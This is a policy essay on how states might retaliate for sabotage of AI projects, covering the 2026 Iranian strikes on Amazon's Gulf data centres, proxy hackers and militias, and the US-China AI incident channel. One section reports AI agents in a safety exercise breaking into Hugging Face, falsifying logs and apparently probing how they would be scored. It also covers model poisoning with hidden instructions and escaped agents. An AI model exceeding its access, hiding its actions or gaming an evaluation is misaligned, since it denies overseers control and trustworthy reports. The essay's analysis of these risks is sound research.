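Iran attacked Amazon's Gulf data centres before dawn on 1 March 2026, the second day of the war. Shahed drones hit the two Emirati sites directly, and a nearby strike damaged the one in Bahrain. Fires broke out, the power failed, and the water used to put out the fires caused further damage. Banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf failed for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026).

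Cloud companies divide each region into several zones so that one can fail without losing customers' data, but in April Amazon lost a second zone in Bahrain and the whole region went offline. On 15 September the company admitted that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that most customers had already moved elsewhere.

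Iran's Revolutionary Guards also published a target list of 29 technology sites in the region, and at the end of March they named 18 companies as potential targets, including American technology firms and the Emirati AI company G42. On 3 April one of their generals, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, released a video with satellite images of the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, a $30 billion data centre project meant for OpenAI. He threatened to destroy it if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power stations and desalination plants. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and funds in the region to give "No finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI companies that help Iran's enemies, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

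Iranian data centres may also have been hit. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*, a syndicated essay by a Georgia Tech doctoral student, cites a Jerusalem Post report that a missile hit a Tehran data centre belonging to the state-owned Bank Sepah on 11 March. American or Israeli forces apparently fired it.

The Guards claimed responsibility for the Amazon strikes and gave Amazon's support for the US military as the reason, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*. It is doubtful that these data centres did any military work. The NDTV essay notes that the United States normally requires cloud companies to keep military data on American soil or on its own bases. In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia think Iran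 very probably aimed at the Emirati sites without knowing whether anyone used them for military purposes. They suggest it wanted to frighten investors, disrupt daily life and send a message to countries that help the United States. They leave open whether Iran's leaders or a more junior commander made the decision, and consider the question largely irrelevant to the strategic effect, but it would matter a great deal to a government choosing a matching response.

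Iran struck Amazon's general cloud facilities as part of a wider war, not in response to an attack on an AI project. In July it hit Amazon in Bahrain again, this time with cruise missiles by its own account, and the reported reasons again did not involve an attack on an AI project. Asia Today's *전쟁 목표물로 떠오르는 AI 데이터센터…중동 5곳 피격*, a Korean report that relays CNN, says the Guards repeated their claim that Amazon served American military intelligence. Williams (2026), in *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed*, describes the strike as a response to American attacks on civilian infrastructure at Darkhovin, in south-western Iran, though this is a thin source.

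The war shows a government comparing unlike harms. Zolfaghari treated a half-built AI campus as equivalent to power stations and water plants. Nobody outside Iran had agreed to that comparison, and an American official could reasonably have thought the campus worth far more or far less.

### What a delayed training run is worth

An attack on an AI project may cause no visible damage. Its main effect may be lost time, which is hard to value. In an example with partly invented numbers, a saboteur starts corrupting a training run on day 40. The engineers notice on day 55, spend ten days finding and removing the cause, and restart from the copy they saved on day 40. The project has lost 25 days.

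One way to value those days is by the cost of the machines. Hindustan Times gives an estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt of AI data centre. If a one-gigawatt site lasts five years, each day costs about $27 million, and 25 days cost about $0.7 billion.

Another way to measure the damage is by its effect on the race. If the project was 90 days ahead of its nearest rival, a 25-day delay has cut its lead by 28%. A government that thinks superintelligence decides who dominates the world may put the loss much higher. Suppose it believes that the delay has raised its chance of coming second from 20% to 25%, and that coming second would be a loss of $10 trillion. The expected loss from the delay is then $500 billion, about 700 times the cost of the machines' time. Both sides can therefore agree that the project lost 25 days and still disagree by a factor of 700 about how much damage was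 done.

The attacker will probably prefer the lower figure. It may even think of 25 days as a warning, the mildest way to make its concern known. If the injured state bases its retaliation on the higher figure, the attacker will consider the response wildly excessive.

Retaliating in kind does not ensure an equal loss. Delaying the rival's own training by 25 days hurts it less if it was already behind and expected to copy the leader. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot otherwise compete. A state in that position has no comparable project for the United States to delay.

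Matching the financial damage fails for a different reason. A missile that wrecked $0.7 billion of equipment would do as much financial damage as the sabotage and destroy only about 1.4% of a one-gigawatt site. But it would also be a visible armed attack on another country's territory and might kill the technicians on shift. On the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, it is two steps above covert sabotage.

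An attack on an AI project may do some of its damage by creating doubt. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden instructions in an American model during training, or merely claim to have done so, and the United States might then hesitate to trust the model with sensitive work. A false claim takes almost no effort, but the target might have to inspect the model for months or retrain it, and inspection may never fully restore confidence.

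Even physical damage can take a long time to measure. In March, a government assessing the Bahrain strike would have seen a disrupted cloud service. By September, after a second outage in April and the missile attack Iran claimed in July, it would have seen a region's data permanently lost. Published accounts do not show how much each event contributed to the loss, so nobody could have said in March what an equal response would be.

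### Shared sites and private owners

Cloud data centres serve many customers at once. The Amazon sites served banks, shops and government offices as well as any AI work, so a strike in retaliation for a sabotaged training run could also stop people from being paid. Jarnecki and Sylvia explain that the law of war allows an attack on a site with both military and civilian uses only if the military benefit outweighs the civilian harm. An attacker can seldom work this out, because cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers and can move a customer's work from one building or country to another.

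A large campus built only for training AI would have fewer bystanders, particularly in a remote place, which is one argument for the siting that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Wildeford and Delaney mention building more specialised AI facilities as a way to support MAIM. But operators can use the same chips to train a model one month and run it for the public the next, so a planner relying on last month's intelligence might hit a site that has since switched from training to public use.

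When a target is privately owned, it can be unclear who has been attacked. The Emirati data centres belonged to an American company, stood on Emirati land and served customers from several countries. The United States, the Emirates and some of those customers' governments could each claim an injury. Each might choose a response it considered measured, but the combined response could be large.

The owner also controls most of the evidence. It knows what failed, when, and how much it lost, and it has customers and investors to reassure. Amazon gave no public update on its Gulf outages between April and September. A company might also describe sabotage as a technical problem to protect its reputation, or blame foreign hackers for its own mistake. A government can demand the records, but it may need to decide on a response before its own experts have reviewed them.

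In response to Iranian drones, owners are now changing their buildings in ways that rivals could misread. The Emirates are considering spreading the Stargate project across the country, putting parts of it underground and defending it with interceptors. Burying a data centre roughly doubles the construction cost and takes more than three years, according to an American bunker seller interviewed in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026). A distant rival that had adopted MAIM's reasoning might take a buried AI site as a sign that its owner planned a bid for dominance.

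### Attack or fault

Covert sabotage is meant to look like an accident, and long training runs fail often enough for it to pass as one. The targeted state then has to decide whether an attack occurred before it can determine who was responsible or how much harm to do in return.

Its answer will depend heavily on what it already believed. Suppose one long run in ten fails badly by itself, and that a failure caused by sabotage looks exactly the same. If rivals sabotage one run in 50, the chance that a given failure was sabotage is:

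0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 17%

If rivals sabotage one run in five, the probability that an attack caused the same failure is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 71%. A government that retaliates whenever it is more than 50% sure of an attack, as the defender does in one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, would do nothing in the first case and retaliate against somebody in the second. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a drawback of making the ladder clear. A government whose rivals announce that they are ready to sabotage it will expect sabotage, and will therefore blame sabotage for more of its ordinary faults.

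Hendrycks and Khoja say that early steps on the escalation ladder can warn a rival that it has gone too far, and Delaney makes the same point. But sabotage can't serve as a warning if nobody recognises it as an attack. If the attacker admits responsibility to make the warning clear, it gives up the secrecy that made covert sabotage the safer step, and the injured government has to respond to an incident it might have preferred to leave unexplained.

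Better monitoring would help, and Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may well catch interference long before the run ends. Finding interference is easier than tracing it to its source, though. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to imitate other countries' coding styles and methods, which would let one state make its attack look like another's. A physical attack could be just as hard to trace. Delaney's list of options for China includes secretly hiring American criminals to cut a data centre's cables or damage its connection to the grid, and anyone the police arrested might not know whom they had worked for.

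## What proxy retaliation would do after an attack on an AI project

Delaney's hired cable-cutters are about the closest thing to proxies in the writing on AI deterrence, but they would carry out the first attack, not the retaliation. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list about 400 open research questions, some of them on retaliation between AI powers. One is how a state could keep its retaliation narrow and explain it clearly, perhaps by showing that it would strike only data centres and not cities. They write as if states would retaliate themselves. No published work appears to connect these questions with the research on proxies, so the two scenarios below are inferences. They assume that proxies would behave much as militias and rebel groups have, and they use invented numbers.

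### Hackers retaliate for a sabotaged training run

Suppose a rival has covertly corrupted a state's training run and set it back 25 days. The government wants to retaliate without escalating the conflict, so it chooses a two-day outage at the rival's main training site. It hires a hacker group that usually makes its money from ransoms. An intelligence officer contacts the group through an online intermediary, pays half the fee in advance and asks for two days of downtime with nothing destroyed.

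The group would rather keep the site down for eight days, because a long outage impresses future customers and gives the group time to look for files to sell. In the model of control, an order for a two-day outage leads to a four-day outage when *L* is 2. A sponsor that has never met the group, and can punish it only by keeping the rest of the fee, probably has an *L* closer to 1, and at 1 the outage lasts five days.

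The group may also steal the AI model. Barnett and Scher write that mutual sabotage works only if AI projects are secure enough to keep out non-state actors but open enough for rival states to see into and disrupt. A hacker group is one of the actors this security is meant to stop. If the sponsor lends it a government's tools to get in, the group can copy the model files, and a state that wanted a two-day outage will have helped criminals steal one of the world's most advanced models.

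A hired group may also fail to break into the training site. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a large project might set so many AIs to fixing bugs that even a state's best hackers would struggle to get in. The group would still want the second half of its fee, so it might attack the local power company instead, which is probably easier.

Malicious code can also spread beyond its target. Causing one outage might take ten operations against the site, its suppliers and the firms that maintain it. If each operation has a 2% chance of spreading, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the United States and Britain attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and halted shipping terminals and factories. A state's own hackers can evidently make this mistake too, but a group that earns its living by infecting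 as many machines as possible has more reason to use code that spreads.

How the adversary interprets the attack depends on whether it sabotaged the training run. If it did, it knows who has a motive, and signs of a criminal gang will not mislead it for long. Otherwise, it sees an unprovoked attack on its most important project. Suppose the sponsor was 71% sure that its run had failed through sabotage, as in one of the cases above, and 80% sure that any sabotage came from this adversary. It was then 57% sure that the adversary had sabotaged the run. A government that acts when it is more than 50% sure would retaliate, with a 43% chance that the hackers were attacking a state that had not sabotaged the run.

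Even an adversary that had attacked the AI project would struggle to tell how much harm the sponsor intended. Its engineers would find intruders in the systems that run the site, but the access needed to switch the machines off for two days would also let the intruders steal or ruin the model. If the outage ran into a third day, the adversary could not know whether it would end the next day.

The adversary might then do exactly what the sponsor did. It hires its own group, with the same preferences and the same *L*, and orders the four days it has just suffered. The first state answers in kind, and so on. Each round follows from the last:

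next outage = (8 + 2 × last outage) / 3

The outages last 4 days, then 5.3, 6.2 and 6.8, approaching the eight days the hackers wanted at the start. Neither government ever orders a longer outage than it suffered. If both had used forces that followed orders exactly, every outage would have lasted two days. A government could order a shorter outage than it suffered, but with *L* at 2, even an order of zero days produces a 2.7-day outage. These two governments can therefore return to two-day outages only if they stop hiring hackers.

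The sponsor's attempt to call off the attack also goes badly. It learns from the news that the outage has passed two days and that a hospital abroad can't open its records. Through the intermediary, it threatens to withhold the rest of the fee. The group might stop, unless it has already sold its access to the site to another gang, but no one can control the code already in the hospital's computers. The sponsor could end the disruption sooner by sending the adversary the technical details or a key that unlocks the files, but that would reveal who hired the hackers.

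### A militia retaliates for a bombed data centre

Suppose the rival openly bombs a data centre where it believes a dangerous model is being trained. It gives an hour's warning and kills nobody. The injured government fears that firing its own missiles would start a war. An allied militia, based in a third country, is within drone range of the rival's data centres and has wanted to attack the rival for months. The government allows the militia to send three drones, at night, at the transformers beside one data centre, on condition that it kills nobody.

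The limits on retaliation fail first in the choice of target. Building AI data centres in remote places spares civilians only if the attacker can reach those places. A militia with short-range drones will hit the cloud site it can reach, which may be on the edge of a city and run the payroll for half the country. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that data centres are costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, so the militia will have little trouble finding one.

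An attacker cannot control how long an outage from a drone strike will last, as the lasting data losses at Amazon's Gulf sites showed. One drone hitting a transformer yard could cause an outage of a few hours or months of repairs, depending on whether spare parts are available, how the fire spreads and what data customers had backed up elsewhere.

Data centres also have staff at night. If each drone has a 3% chance of killing someone, the three that the government allowed would carry a 9% risk of at least one death. A militia that has waited months for permission may launch more than three, and 20 drones would carry a 46% risk.

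A rival might give a warning before attacking an AI project, hit one building and kill nobody, only for a militia to send drones at a civilian cloud site while the militia's sponsor says nothing. The rival may conclude that the sponsor has rejected its restraint. It also can't tell whether the drones are the whole response or cover for missiles still to come. The sponsor could remove that doubt by announcing that the response is over, but only by admitting that it sent the militia.

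The sponsor's own territory is also more exposed than Iran's was after Tower 22, when the United States did not attack Iran itself. In this scenario the rival has already bombed the sponsor's territory, so doing it again is a smaller step. The rival also has a strong reason to strike again, since it attacked out of fear of the AI project, and the militia's drones give it an excuse to destroy whatever part of the project survived.

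The sponsor will probably want to call the militia off quickly, especially if the two governments have started talking about inspections or compensation. But the militia may want to continue, because burning a foreign technology company's building has brought it publicity and the rival's reprisals are now killing its fighters. While the order to stop passes from one commander to the next, each new drone attack makes the sponsor's promise of calm less believable. The country where the militia is based may also be bombed, although it has no AI project and no part in the quarrel.

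### How these disputes would differ from the militia cases

Iran used militias against the United States partly because it could not win a direct fight. The United States and China can reach each other's AI projects with their own hackers, agents and missiles, and could do so more precisely than anyone they might hire. Salehyan conjectures that states use their own forces when they need control, and a government that thinks its place in the world depends on AI will want control. The proxy scenarios therefore fit middle powers better, such as a state that hosts data centres and has no long-range weapons. Strong states may still want deniability, however. The United States used Cuban exiles in the 1960s even though all its own forces were available. In 2025 the US Justice Department alleged that I-Soon, a Chinese company, hacked targets for two Chinese ministries and also broke into others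 on its own initiative, then tried to sell the ministries what it had stolen. Hiring a contractor that chooses some of its own targets is an obvious risk for a state that wants to keep its retaliation limited.

Another difference is that the first attack may itself be deniable. Everyone can see a wrecked radar station, and the state that lost it can explain what it is retaliating for. A government whose training run was covertly sabotaged may prefer to hide the loss, because announcing it would alarm investors and tell other rivals that its project is vulnerable. It then cannot say that the outage at the rival's site was retaliation, so the public sees only a crime and the rival has to guess whether the two events are connected. One advantage of silence is that if nobody dies and the hackers don't boast, both governments can leave the exchange unacknowledged, as Carson describes Washington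 and Moscow doing over the air war in Korea.

Ordinary accidents will also look like retaliation, because cyberattacks and software faults have similar symptoms. In mid-November 2026 the United States had a week of outages. The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026) describes a failure that affected hundreds of millions of Microsoft users and a nationwide grounding that disrupted more than 18,000 flights. The country's top intelligence official said the outages were unconnected, came from maintenance and technical changes, and were not a state-sponsored attack. Cybersecurity experts blamed companies' haste to patch flaws that AI tools had found. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, Democrats in Congress thought the administration had been slow to explain the outages. Within days the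 White House replaced its national cyber director.

No one has publicly reported that a Chinese AI training run was sabotaged shortly before the aircraft were grounded. If Washington had sabotaged one a week earlier, officials would have had to decide whether the groundings were Beijing's retaliation, while the person who coordinates cyber policy was being replaced. Faults of this kind will probably become more common as AI finds more software flaws and companies rush to fix them. A state that retaliates covertly by hacking therefore risks being blamed for breakdowns it did not cause.

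A drone that misses lands within a few kilometres of its target, but malicious code can reach any computer that runs the same software, including computers in the sponsor's own country. Code also becomes less effective with use. Barnett and Scher wonder whether repeated sabotage is viable, since each side would close the gaps that the other had used. A state that gives a hired group one of its best tools may lose it in exchange for a two-day outage, and the adversary can copy the tool and use it in return.

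Fear of falling behind would make governments less patient about attribution. Suppose investigators are 55% sure of the culprit after a week and would be 85% sure after two months. A government could tolerate that wait after an attack on a radar station, but one that expects a rival to reach superintelligence within six months would be giving up a third of the time it thinks it has left. Waiting is a disadvantage, though, only if the retaliation achieves something that depends on speed. Causing a two-day outage does not make up for 25 lost days. Quick retaliation might deter a second act of sabotage, which is a better reason to hurry, but only if it hits the right state.

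The fear may also be exaggerated. CNAS (2026) argues that building AGI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant, because the state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might find some uses unworkable or too expensive. If that is right, a government could survive coming second by a few weeks and can safely wait for better evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues fear the opposite, so how much haste is reasonable depends on a disagreement that governments cannot settle during a crisis.

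Finally, deaths would change what the dispute is about. Covert sabotage causes financial losses and delays, which two governments can negotiate over. If a militia's drone kills three engineers, the adversary's leaders have to respond to the deaths, whatever they think about the AI race. Few people can train advanced models, so the adversary may also suspect that the militia killed the engineers on purpose to slow its project. Many such engineers work abroad, so their deaths can draw in other governments, as the deaths of two technicians in Kuwait drew in Italy.

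### AI agents in place of hackers

A government could also give the task to *AI agents*, programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents can be faster than people, they need no fee, and a captured agent has no officer to name. But they can also go beyond their instructions. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The agents falsified logs to hide their actions. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

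In some respects, the agents closely resembled an unruly proxy. OpenAI had set them a task, and they did harm it had not asked for. They also hid their activity, which lowers the chance of detection just as a militia's secrecy does. A sponsor in OpenAI's position learns from the victim that its proxy went too far. By OpenAI's own account, it worked out that the attackers were its agents about a week later, after Hugging Face had made the break-in public.

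The reasons for the overshoot were different, however. METR, a research organisation that investigated the episode, thought the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the exercise would be scored. A militia commander wants revenge, recruits or power at home, whatever the sponsor says. In the model's terms, an agent's *b* comes from its training and from how its operator set up the task, so an operator who finds the problem in time can change it. The other half of the model fits less well, because threatening to cut off an agent's money is pointless. Operators control agents by testing them, watching them and limiting what they can reach, and in July the limits failed.

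Copies of one model also tend to fail together. If ten separate hacker crews each carry out one of the operations described above, there is an 18% chance that at least one operation spreads, and usually only one would. If ten copies of an agent share a flaw that has a 2% chance of being triggered, the chance that any operation spreads is only 2%, but all ten would spread at once. The average number of operations that spread is 0.2 in both cases, but an adversary that saw ten simultaneous attacks would find it hard to believe they were an accident.

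AI agents could be easier to recall than human proxies. An operator can switch off agents on its own computers within minutes, without having to persuade them or let them save face. That advantage disappears if the agents have moved to other machines, or if the operator doesn't know they have gone beyond the target. AI agents also attack faster than people, so an hour's delay in noticing a problem does more harm.

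The July attack is evidence about controlling agents, not about sponsors, because OpenAI is a company and was not retaliating against anyone. Agents that a government runs itself are closer to a weapon than to a proxy, because they don't exist as a group apart from it. Using them also weakens the government's deniability, since investigators who trace an attack to a particular model will usually arrive at a known company in a known country.

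The July attack may have created a new excuse. A government that orders its agents to disrupt a rival's training site can now say that the agents escaped from a test, and the claim would not be absurd. Baliga and colleagues' reasoning applies here, because real escapes give cover to deliberate attacks. The reverse mistake, taking a real escape for a deliberate attack, is at least as dangerous. If several hundred American agents broke into a Chinese laboratory without orders, Beijing would have to decide whether Washington had sent them, perhaps before the company that built them knew what had happened.

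Hired groups could use AI agents too. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the spread of capable AI hackers would lower the barriers for rogue actors. A government that hires a gang whose agents do most of the work can lose control in two places, between itself and the gang and between the gang and its software.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed keeping people in charge of military AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The Chinese state news agency's account was looser, saying that Xi had called for AI to be kept under human control. Even on Bessent's account, the agreement might not cover a two-day outage caused by a hired gang, because the outage might not count as major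 and the gang is not part of the military.

### Using one's own forces, openly

The surest way to avoid a proxy going further than its sponsor intends is not to use one. A state that cuts off a rival's site with its own cyber force can stop after two days, announce that it has stopped and explain why. Iran's missile strike on Al Asad in 2020 shows how useful such a statement is. Acting openly also removes the reason for keeping control loose, because the state has no link to a proxy to hide.

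Retaliating openly with the state's own forces has drawbacks. The state has to admit that it attacked another country, which may make it harder for the rival's leaders to let the matter drop. It also has to persuade others that the first sabotage happened, which means publishing evidence that its intelligence services would rather keep secret. And regular forces make mistakes too, as the Iranian crew that shot down the Ukrainian airliner did.

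A government can also respond openly without attacking anything, by closing consulates, charging the people responsible or restricting trade. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and Beijing objected. A restriction like this would suit a measured response fairly well because it can slow a rival's AI work, kills nobody and can end on a chosen date, though Washington was not retaliating for sabotage in this case. Its weakness is that Washington already uses it, and a state that has restricted most of what it can for other reasons has little left to add after an attack.

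### Barring lethal and spreading means

A sponsor that insists on using a proxy can at least limit what it supplies. The downing of MH17 showed how much can depend on withholding one weapon. In a dispute over AI projects, the sponsor could limit the proxy to tools that work only on the target's machines, erase themselves after two days and encrypt files with a key the sponsor holds. If this cuts the chance that a tool spreads beyond the target from 2% to 0.2% per operation, the chance of this happening at least once in ten operations falls from 18% to about 2%.

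A sponsor can restrict a proxy to non-lethal tools only if the proxy depends on the sponsor for its tools. A ransom gang has its own, and a militia that has stored drones for years can ignore a rule against using them. Non-lethal tools can also kill indirectly. Switching off a data centre for two days may do no physical harm, but a two-day outage at a power company in midwinter may kill people, and a hired group may well pick the power company.

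### Messages sent in advance

Barnett and Scher suggest that states could make mutual sabotage more stable by telling each other which violations lead to escalation, avoiding large jumps in the severity of the response, and agreeing on ways to de-escalate. A state might announce, for example, that it will answer covert sabotage by disrupting one site for a similar length of time, that it will warn the operator first, and that it will spend sixty days reviewing the evidence before acting. The waiting period seems the most useful part, because it gives a rival that knows it is under suspicion time to offer evidence of its innocence or quietly compensate the victim.

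A state's message about the size of its response is only as reliable as the forces that carry it out. If the state promises a two-day outage and its proxy hackers cause a four-day one, the rival will think the state lied, and the promise will have done more harm than silence. Advance messages therefore work much better when the state uses its own forces. A government could also promise not to use proxies at all, but a violation would be hard to prove, and a rival that believed the promise might blame the wrong culprit for a proxy attack.

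If a government promises a precise penalty, a rival can also decide that the penalty is worth accepting, and the government will find it hard not to respond even when the evidence is poor. The American warning of 2019 over a single death put Washington in that position.

### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, just after the US and Chinese leaders met in Washington, the White House said the two countries had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The channel is meant to help de-escalate serious incidents, but the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents the channel would cover or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας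 για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and argues that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before an incident requires them to use the channel.

Progress since then has been slow. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. By late November neither government appears to have said that the channel was working. Xi and Trump are due to meet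 again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The experts VOA interviewed expected it to deal mainly with accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country, as happened in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo said both governments would first need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. OpenAI took about a week to identify its own agents, so even with a good reporting rule, the other government might decide whom to blame before it was told.

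If an agent escapes or code spreads, a working channel could let one government tell the other what had happened and how to stop it before anyone chose a reprisal. This is harder when a proxy carried out the retaliation, because the hacker group's sponsor would have to confess to the attack to report that its own contractors had gone too far. The sponsor could instead blame "criminals" and offer the technical details anyway. The adversary might not believe the story, but it would still get the fix, and the offer would suggest that the sponsor wanted the damage to end.

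If a sponsor said that its proxy's excess damage was an accident, the adversary would have to consider that this might be false, since a state that had deliberately caused a four-day outage would also call it an accident. Melanie Sisson of Brookings separated accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A hired group that does more damage than its sponsor intended fits partly into both categories, because the attack is deliberate but the extra damage is not. The sponsor's message will be more believable if it also takes action that requires some sacrifice, as Kennedy did when he backed his 1963 letter to Khrushchev with a crackdown on the Cuban exile raiders.

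The channel would also have to keep working during the disputes it is meant for. Triolo thought it could be useful when tension is high, but that its durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A rival can learn from a report of a failed training run how far along the project was and where it was weak. An injured government could use the channel only to ask whether the other side was responsible. The other side would say no whether or not it was, but asking would at least show that the injured government had not yet decided. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal to test the current goodwill.

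The line connects only two governments. In both scenarios, the state most likely to use a proxy is a weaker one, and neither it nor the militia's host country would have access to the line.
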